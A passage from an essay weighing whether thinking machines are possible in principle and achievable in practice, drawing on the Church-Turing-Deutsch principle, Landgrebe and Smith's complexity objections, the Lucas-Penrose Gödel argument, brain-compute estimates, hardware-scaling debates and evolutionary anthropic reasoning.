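Brains show that thinking matter is possible, but they evolved and grow without anyone building them. In *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, Deutsch explains why an object can be possible without it following that anyone can build it. In the theory of computation, a working fusion reactor is just another state of matter, and preparing a state is never a fundamental problem, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can build a reactor. Deutsch therefore proposed a "constructor theory", which would state what physical objects can be constructed and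 from what resources. Physics permits the construction of a brain as well as its existence, since a fertilised cell develops into a thinking adult in about twenty years. This doesn't settle whether people can direct a process like that or replace it with another.

People also disagree about what counts as a machine. In his 1950 paper, Turing thought it was probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell, but said that nobody would call this constructing a thinking machine. He restricted his question to digital computers. The philosopher John Searle, whom Rapaport quotes, was happy to call brains machines, while Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are. Whoever is right about the word, it matters more whether something other than living tissue can do what brains do. Brains are weaker evidence for that, because every example is made of cells. An argument from brains to digital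 machines therefore needs a reason to think that the material doesn't matter.

### The Church-Turing thesis and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The theory of computation may supply that reason, but writers often confuse two of its claims. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by rote with a pencil and unlimited paper, time and patience. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is that a universal computer can simulate every physical system.

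The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists prominent authors who credit Turing with more than he showed. For example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved that his universal machine can compute anything that a computer of any architecture can. Turing actually proved that one universal machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do. He also argued that Turing machines can do any rote calculation, but he didn't think this could be proved mathematically. So Turing's 1936 paper alone doesn't show that a computer can do what a brain does, unless brains work by following rules that a person could carry out with pencil and paper.

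Logic alone doesn't show that ordinary Turing machines can compute everything any machine could, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary accelerating Turing machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether a given program ever stops, the machine writes 0 in an answer square and runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After two moments the square holds the right answer, which no ordinary Turing machine can find for every program. The description contains no contradiction, so only physics could rule such a machine out.

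Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised with finite resources. "Finite means" requires that in each step only a finite part of the computer moves, that the motion depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for it has a finite description. A simulation is perfect if a program makes the computer's behaviour indistinguishable from the original system's. This means that if experimenters prepare and measure both in corresponding ways, the results have the same probabilities, whatever happens inside the computer.

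Deutsch presented his principle as the physical assertion underlying the Church-Turing thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* credits the principle with leading Deutsch to the universal quantum computer, but calls it a mistake to treat the principle as the real basis of the theory of computation. The argument about brains needs the principle to be true, but does not depend on how it relates to the Church-Turing thesis.

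### What Deutsch proved and what is still a conjecture

Taken strictly, the principle fails for classical physics and ordinary computers. The possible states of a classical system form a continuum, like the points on a line, while the possible inputs to a Turing machine form a list, and no list can include every point on a line. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, which stores data in quantum states, and proved that it can perfectly simulate any real physical system whose state space has finitely many dimensions. Roughly, this means that measurements can tell only finitely many of the system's states apart with certainty. The proof covers systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, as brains do.

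That result makes the principle compatible with quantum theory. It doesn't show that the principle is true, because someone would also have to establish that every finite system in nature has a state space of that kind. In 1985 Deutsch wrote that this question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. The evidence he gave came from the physics of black holes, which suggests that a region with surface area A has at most

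N = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. N is unimaginably large, but it is finite, and the proof requires nothing more.

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests that the principle may be deducible from the laws of physics if "perfect" simulation is relaxed to simulation as close as anyone likes. Quantum theory alone isn't enough to deduce it. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) explain why in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, using an example of Nielsen's. The theory's basic rules require only that changes in a closed system be unitary, which means that they are reversible and that probabilities still add up to one. The rules therefore permit a system that takes a number i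 and a bit, and flips the bit exactly when the i-th Turing machine eventually stops, because that change is unitary. But such a system would solve the halting problem.

Further physical assumptions rule such systems out. The logician Robin Gandy showed how in 1980 for classical physics. He assumed that the laws are the same at all places and times, that a finite region has finitely many states, that influences travel at a limited speed, and that everything outside a finite region starts in a blank resting state. If space is divided into equal cubes, each cube has the same finite list of possible states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cubes. A single finite table therefore describes how every cube changes, and a Turing machine can apply it one cube at a time. Arrighi and Dowek prove a quantum version with adapted assumptions and show that each of Gandy's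 assumptions is necessary. For example, if a cube could hold any whole number, its rule of change could be an uncomputable function.

The principle is thus a conjecture with known conditions, and physicists can look for evidence about each one. *Quantum gravity computers* counts the everyday success of simulating bridges before they are built and cars in wind tunnels as evidence for the principle. Deutsch's later statements are stronger than his proof. In his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, he writes that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, but his 1985 paper supports only the claim that AGI is probably possible, if nature is as finite as it seems.

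### From a brain to a simulation

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument they oppose in three steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system that can be realised with finite resources.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes to any desired precision.

Nothing in principle rules out simulating a brain. In quantum theory, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) describes how an isolated system changes over a time t. Here H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. Anyone who knows H and the starting state can calculate every later state.

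The conclusion is about a simulation, so getting from it to a thinking machine requires another premise, that a simulated brain with suitable inputs and outputs would perform the tasks of a real one. A simulated calculation produces the same answer as the original, and a simulated chess player produces real chess moves, although a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport makes this point about information-based processes in general, including cognition. A thinking machine, as defined here, only has to perform the tasks, even if, as some philosophers would object, the simulation would understand nothing.

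An ordinary digital computer can in turn simulate a quantum computer. Arrighi and Dowek note that a person could reproduce a quantum computer's work with pencil and paper by multiplying matrices, though very inefficiently. *Quantum gravity computers* states that a classical computer can simulate any finite-dimensional quantum system to arbitrary accuracy, but that the resources needed generally grow exponentially. Just writing down the joint state of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has far more than 300 particles, so if thinking depended on the joint quantum state of all of them, an ordinary computer could simulate it only in principle.

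### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system. The parts of such a system depend on one another, its behaviour varies with context, energy keeps flowing through it, and it has no stable set of possible states. Explicit equations can capture the behaviour of what they call logic systems, but they say nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require such a model. They apply the same conclusion even to the intelligence of crows.

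Their 2026 paper defends this position against the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. They correctly object that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem, as Deutsch himself said. They also claim that the argument "establishes nothing" against them, but an unproven premise can still make a conclusion more likely. Their book compares AGI with a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it violates principles such as the conservation of energy, and they accept those principles because well-tested theories obey them. Deutsch claims the same kind of status for his principle. It has been tested less than the conservation of energy, so it deserves less confidence, but it still deserves some.

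The more serious objection, from Landgrebe and Smith, is that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate a brain, because a brain contains about 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They don't claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both. Listing the particles at a billion a second would take about three billion years. Quantum theory also implies that no measurement can reveal the complete unknown state of a single system, so no technology could make an exact copy of a particular living person's quantum state.

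But a thinking machine need not be a copy of anyone. Rapaport points out that there is no "generic brain" to copy and that human ability covers a range, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. He distinguishes simulating an agent's behaviour (producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method) from emulating it (following the same internal procedure). Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires detailed emulation, while much AI research aims only at simulation.

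A cochlear implant replaces the work of some 3,500 sound-sensing cells in the inner ear with a microphone, a processor and around twenty electrodes. Many deaf people can follow speech with it, even though it doesn't model those cells particle by particle and the hearing it provides is cruder than natural hearing. Hearing is very different from reasoning, so this shows only that function can survive a drastic loss of detail in one part of the nervous system.

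Landgrebe and Smith would reply that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. They point to neurological disease and drugs, which disrupt thinking by disturbing only part of how the brain works. These cases show that the parts matter to a brain, but other designs may not need them, just as an electric car doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol car does.

Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory, meaning one of the many courses events could have taken. For the kind of system they have in mind, one trajectory doesn't reveal the average over all the possible ones, so simulating a brain wouldn't provide a predictive model of an open environment. This is correct about forecasting, but a thinking machine has to respond to events, which it can do without forecasting all of them. If engineers connected an exact simulation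 of a brain to cameras, microphones and a keyboard, it would respond to new events as that brain would. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that human brains respond adequately to such events without any preparation, so they can't consistently claim that an exact simulation would lack this ability, because a simulation that lacked it wouldn't be exact.

The same distinction answers their claim, in a passage Rapaport quotes from their book, that approximate models of complex systems must fail because the results "deviate exponentially from reality". Take a weather model whose errors double every day. An error of one part in a million grows to full size in about twenty days, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. After that the model is useless for forecasting the weather on a particular date, but it may still produce realistic weather, with fronts, dry spells and plausible amounts of rain. Similarly,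 an approximate simulation of a brain would soon stop behaving as the original would have, but a small change such as a different breakfast would also have changed the original's behaviour. The simulation would fail only if the approximation destroyed the ability to think, and exponential growth of errors doesn't show that it would.

### Building what nobody can model

Engineers often build things before they can analyse them. James Watt was selling steam engines decades before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith list steam engines and computers among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis, although people build both. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the internet, the global economy and large language models. Nobody wrote a language model's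 parameters by hand, and researchers are still trying to work out what its internal activity means.

A reader of the post replied that these examples miss the point. As the reader understands them, Landgrebe and Smith claim that emulating complex systems has limits whether or not anybody understands those systems, because training requires representative data and human intelligence provides none. The examples do refute the general assumption that builders need a predictive model of what they build, but they don't show that training can produce a thinking machine. That depends on what a system can learn from the available data.

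The examples also differ because a thinking machine has to reach a definite standard across many tasks, while nobody had to make the global economy match a specification. Builders who can't predict the machine's behaviour have to test whether it meets that standard. That makes the job harder, but aircraft makers also test designs in wind tunnels because they can't calculate every detail of turbulent air.

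Landgrebe and Smith's "cannot" combines several kinds of limit. Nobody can read out the exact quantum state of a particular brain. That limit is fundamental, but it only prevents exact copying. The labour of recording 10²⁶ particles is a resource limit. The lack of mathematics for predicting complex systems is a methodological limit, because it affects people who try to build a machine by first writing down a complete model. Rapaport compares their argument to claiming that the only way to the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Methods that don't start from a complete model may also fail, but for different reasons.

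To turn the lack of models into a fundamental limit, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no process can produce a thinking system without someone first having a predictive model of one. Brains refute that claim, since they grow without anyone modelling them. Landgrebe and Smith could instead claim that no new mathematics will ever help. Their book argues that the mathematical discovery needed would have to be more far-reaching than calculus, and cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. Without a proof that no new mathematics could help, Landgrebe and Smith are still inferring that thinking machines are impossible from the lack of a known way to model them, which is the reverse of inferring that they are possible from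 the lack of a known limit.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding that the limit is not fundamental. They write that simulability in principle is compatible with their view that the models are unobtainable in practice. In the terms used here, they leave thinking machines possible in principle but deny that they are achievable. They still call AGI impossible and say that no machine will ever achieve it.

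### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The best-known attempt to identify a fundamental limit comes from logic. The philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof.

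For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

Lucas's argument then goes as follows:

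1. Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that a certain mathematician can establish.
2. The machine follows a program, so these statements are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel statement G, so the machine never produces G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

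The same reasoning would apply to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine could match the mathematician.

The trouble is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument, that the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. By the first two steps, F contains everything she can establish, so she would have to establish the consistency of her own mathematical reasoning. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can do any better.

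Experience suggests people can't reliably tell whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of his work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from those laws. Frege was among the best logicians in history, and he had believed his system was consistent.

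Lucas replied that people who find a contradiction withdraw something, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a programmer can also write a program that makes guesses, checks them and withdraws the ones that fail. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent such a program from stating G, because the program can state things it hasn't proved. Turing had seen this in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". In 1950 he added that although any particular machine has limits of this kind, nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

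Penrose tried to avoid the problem in his 1994 version. A mathematician supposes that her reasoning is equivalent to a system F. Since she trusts her reasoning, she trusts F and also the stronger system F′ made by adding the assumption "I am F". She can then see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it. This contradicts the supposition, since F′ was meant to include everything she could work out on that assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the premise that she knows her reasoning is sound. That premise leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine, so the argument gives no particular reason to drop that assumption.

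Paul Benacerraf noted in 1967 that a person might also be equivalent to a formal system without knowing which one. A system that captured everything a human brain could prove might be too long for anyone to read, in which case nobody could write down its Gödel statement or recognise it as true. A machine could then match every mathematician on every problem mathematicians can tackle without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

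Penrose concluded that brains exploit some undiscovered physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The basic rules of quantum theory allow uncomputable processes, as Nielsen's example shows, but that is no evidence that brains contain any. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that delicate quantum states in the brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take a thousandth of a second or more to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation in 2002. They estimated between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second, and argued that the ordered water and gel around the microtubules could extend this to hundredths of a second, long enough to affect the firing of a nerve cell.

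If Penrose were right that the brain uses a noncomputable physical process, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would be false for both ordinary and quantum computers, and the fact that brains are physical would no longer show that a digital computer could simulate them. Brains would still be physical objects that think, however, and engineers who discovered the process might be able to use it in a device of their own. Even a successful Lucas-Penrose argument of this kind would therefore establish a limit on computers but not on all machines.

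## From possible in principle to achievable

Even if no fundamental limit exists and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true, so that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, people might still never build a thinking machine. It might need more computing power than they can obtain, its design might be too hard to find, or it might depend on knowledge they never acquire.

### The brain's computing power

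For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He measured speed in floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored to a limited number of digits.

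The method Carlsmith takes most seriously starts with the number of signals passed between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between these cells, and an average synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, it has to perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was below 10 per cent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

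That speed is no longer expensive. In 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them could in theory have reached 10¹⁵.

A machine also has to learn, so the total number of operations matters as well as the speed. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs about 10²⁴ in all. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the largest training runs with published estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The ratio between the two depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

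| Brain's operations a second | Total over 30 years | Lifetimes in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Carlsmith points out that memory can matter as much as arithmetic, which the comparison treats as the scarce resource. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

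The estimate of 10²⁴ operations also assumes that a machine learns as much from each operation as a person does. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in training. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program played about 27 times as many. The estimate also leaves out the structure that a newborn's brain already has, which evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

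If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers have already spent hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation on a single system. Anything such a system still can't do would then be due to its method or data rather than a lack of computation. If the true figure is 10²¹ operations per second, a training run would have to be 2,000 times larger than the largest so far to match one lifetime. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and at that rate the increase would take five or six years.

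### Landauer's bound

Physics does set a minimum energy cost for some computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20/(3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second.

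If each operation in the brain's computation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, and a computer shouldn't need more than that to match it. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A computation that never erases anything can in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound. Some physical processes also take a lot of arithmetic to simulate, even though they erase little information.

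Today's computers use far more energy than the bound requires. Suppose a computer performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and erases a thousand bits in each. At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the minimum power is 10¹⁸ × 3 × 10⁻²¹, or 0.003 watts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, more than 200,000 times as much. The energy that computers use today is therefore a resource limit rather than a fundamental one.

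### Has hardware stopped improving?

Engineers may be unable to build everything that the laws of physics allow. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in the essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025) that computer hardware is already close to its practical limits. He complains that people discuss AI as if it were pure thought, when every computation has to happen in a physical place and requires moving data.

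Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel between the memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. A larger memory takes up more space, so its contents are on average further away and take longer to fetch. Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip that can do 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use that capacity. In his view, graphics chips' performance for their cost peaked around 2018, and the gains since then came from changes that nobody can repeat for long. For example, designers went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and they can't reduce the number of bits much further.

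He combines this with the claim that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While chips were improving exponentially, they offset that growth, and progress cost about the same each year. Now the cost has to grow exponentially, so he expects only one or two more years of scaling, until the end of 2027 at the latest.

Diminishing returns show that a goal is out of reach only if we also know how far away it is. If each equal step in ability costs ten times as much as the one before, a goal three steps away costs 1,000 times as much as today's systems, which may be affordable. A goal twelve steps away costs a trillion times as much, which isn't. Dettmers doesn't estimate the number of steps. He also requires AGI to do physical work, and part of his case is that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. A thinking machine, as defined here, would not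 have to do physical work.

*From AGI to ASI* gives a more optimistic account of the trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to ten. The sixty-year average could hide a recent slowdown in chips, but even if Dettmers is right and the 1.5 has fallen to 1, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year. The growth in investment is less likely to last. Ten more years at 2.5-fold would multiply spending by about 9,500, which no economy could support. If hardware and spending both stopped growing, only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms would be left.

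Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply to Dettmers by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run AI models on chips. Fu says leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that current models do not yet reflect what the newest hardware makes possible, because developers trained them on older hardware.

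Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would be a one-time fivefold gain, equal to a little over one year of growth in training runs at the current fourfold annual rate. The full gain may not be achievable. Utilisation is low partly because chips wait for data, and Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data when the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Even if both are right about the hardware, they could be wrong about thinking machines.

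Some of the best evidence that progress doesn't depend on hardware alone comes from Dettmers's own work. In 2024 he took a small language model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs. The model kept misspelling the names of functions, so he added a search for the nearest match, and he made sure its commands were properly closed. After these and similar repairs to the software around it, the model solved 24 per cent of the problems, close to the score of a leading commercial model at the time.

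### What evolution's success is worth

Evolution produced the human brain without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that human engineers, who do have foresight, should therefore be able to produce human-level AI, probably before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) tested this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and found a gap in it.

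They first asked how much computing power it would take to repeat the search. Counting mainly insects, they estimated that about 10²⁵ nerve cells are alive at any time. A very simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, operations a second. With simpler or more detailed models, their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. A year at 10³⁷ is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, roughly 10¹⁸ times the largest training runs in Epoch AI's estimates.

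Engineers wouldn't have to copy all of that. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. With a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, the search would take less computation than training runs that developers have already completed, but with a reduction of 5 it would remain infeasible.

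All these figures also depend on the assumption that evolution needed only one planet to produce intelligence. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or it may take so much luck that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everybody who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the available evidence is limited to cases in which somebody is there to observe it.

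The conclusion depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading candidates with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in some group. Before she sees her room number, she considers heads and tails equally likely, but if the number is 10 or lower, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so she starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and a room number of 10 or lower brings her back to even odds.

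Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that intelligence appears on all of them if it is easy to evolve and on exactly one if it is hard. Suppose also that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If we treat Earth as a planet chosen at random, intelligence is 1,000 times as likely to have evolved here if it is easy, so the probability of "easy" rises to about 0.999. The self-sampling assumption leaves that probability at 0.5, because on both hypotheses every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption raises it to about 0.999, because there would be 1,000 times as many civilisations in our position if intelligence is easy to evolve.

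With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, self-indication multiplies the odds against the hard hypothesis by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1. Many people find it suspicious that this rule could tell us so much about biology without any biological evidence. Under the same rule, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. The self-sampling assumption has a different weakness, since its answers can change with the group of observers one chooses to count.

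Even under self-sampling, our existence is evidence against the hard hypothesis unless the universe has enough planets for intelligence to be likely to arise somewhere. If intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the universe has only 10²⁴ planets, there would almost certainly be no observers, so even one civilisation would be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis. A selection effect can explain our existence despite such odds only if the universe is vastly larger than the part astronomers can see, as some cosmologists think it is.

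### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, partly avoids the selection effect. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they aren't bound to find it in octopuses as well. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One crow, called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

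Suppose that half of all planets with observers would also have something like an octopus if an octopus's abilities are easy to evolve, but only one in a thousand would if they are hard to evolve. Finding octopuses on Earth then multiplies the odds that these abilities are easy to evolve by 500, even under the self-sampling assumption.

This covers only the evolution from primitive nervous systems to crows and octopuses. Nervous systems may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and so may some obscure feature of the worm that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. In slides on the same argument, Shulman allows for this possibility and also for the possibility that the hard part was getting from animals like crows or chimpanzees to people. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence that reaching it is hard, because the first species to do so may prevent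 others from following, and people have already driven many species to extinction.

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about the parts that convergence doesn't cover. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves early in Earth's habitable period, but about 80 per cent of that period has passed. He concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, on average, than the time available, so most planets like Earth never produce it.

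But the same model limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. Suppose evolution had to complete n steps in order, each with an average waiting time much longer than the habitable period. Among the few planets that succeed in time, the share that finish within the first fraction f of the period is fⁿ. For f = 0.8, this is 0.21 with seven steps and about 0.00001 with fifty. Earth's history therefore fits a handful of such steps but not dozens. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

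A step that was hard for evolution needn't be hard for an engineer. Several of the most likely candidates for hard steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, have nothing to do with designing software. The evolutionary record therefore makes it less likely that the design of a brain is extremely hard to find. But Shulman and Bostrom stress that optimism about human engineers needs separate support, because a search that took evolution a billion years on one planet may be far too long for people.

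### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch has a more general reason for thinking that whatever is possible is achievable. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change somebody might want to make with given resources in a given time is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. If a permitted change stayed out of reach whatever anybody knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the change wouldn't have been permitted after all. Deutsch made a related claim to the science writer John Horgan, who reports in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he sees "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge other than laws of physics".

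If "the right knowledge" means any knowledge that could exist, the argument is plausible, but it then covers cases that nobody would ordinarily call achievable. Anyone who has the combination to a 100-digit lock can open it in a couple of minutes, while someone guessing a billion combinations a second should expect to take about 10⁸³ years. Physics permits the lock to open and the right knowledge exists, but the guesser can't realistically find it. If someone proved that finding the design of a thinking machine was intractable, the design would be out of reach in the same way.

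Deutsch could reply that people usually make discoveries by looking for explanations rather than trying every possibility, and that a good explanation rules out vast numbers of possibilities at once. The workings of a brain presumably have an explanation to find, unlike a random combination. The human genome also suggests that the inherited part of the design isn't very long. The genome has about three billion letters in an alphabet of four, or less than a gigabyte, although a cell needs a lot of other machinery to read it. These points make the design of a brain look more like a law of nature than a random combination, but they don't show how long people will take to work it out.

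In the interview with Horgan, Deutsch distinguishes optimism as a principle, that reason and science can supply any knowledge people need, from his expectation that progress will continue, which is a forecast about people. In the talk recorded in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent. The claim that AGI is inevitable doesn't follow from the dichotomy alone, because it also depends on the forecast.

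### Fusion power

Controlled nuclear fusion has been possible in principle and unavailable in practice for more than seventy years. The Sun runs on fusion, and the United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, so nobody doubts that physics permits it. Physicists even know what a reactor has to achieve. John Lawson worked out the basic condition in 1955, and in its modern form for the easiest fuel it is roughly

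nTτ ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³,

where n is the density of the hot fuel, T its temperature and τ the time for which it holds its heat.

In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel capsule by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station yet sells electricity from fusion. The dichotomy applies to fusion as much as to anything else, but it has never helped predict when fusion power would arrive or how much it would cost.

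Physicists can use Lawson's condition to measure how far fusion research still has to go. Nobody has a similar formula for intelligence, so people who disagree about how far away thinking machines are can't settle the question by measurement.

People trying to build thinking machines do have a better natural model than fusion researchers, who have the Sun. The Sun confines its fuel with its own gravity, and each cubic metre of its core produces only about 300 watts, less than a toaster uses. A useful reactor has to confine its fuel in another way and produce far more power per cubic metre. The brain already does everything a thinking machine would have to do, and it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts.

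### Is it only a matter of time?

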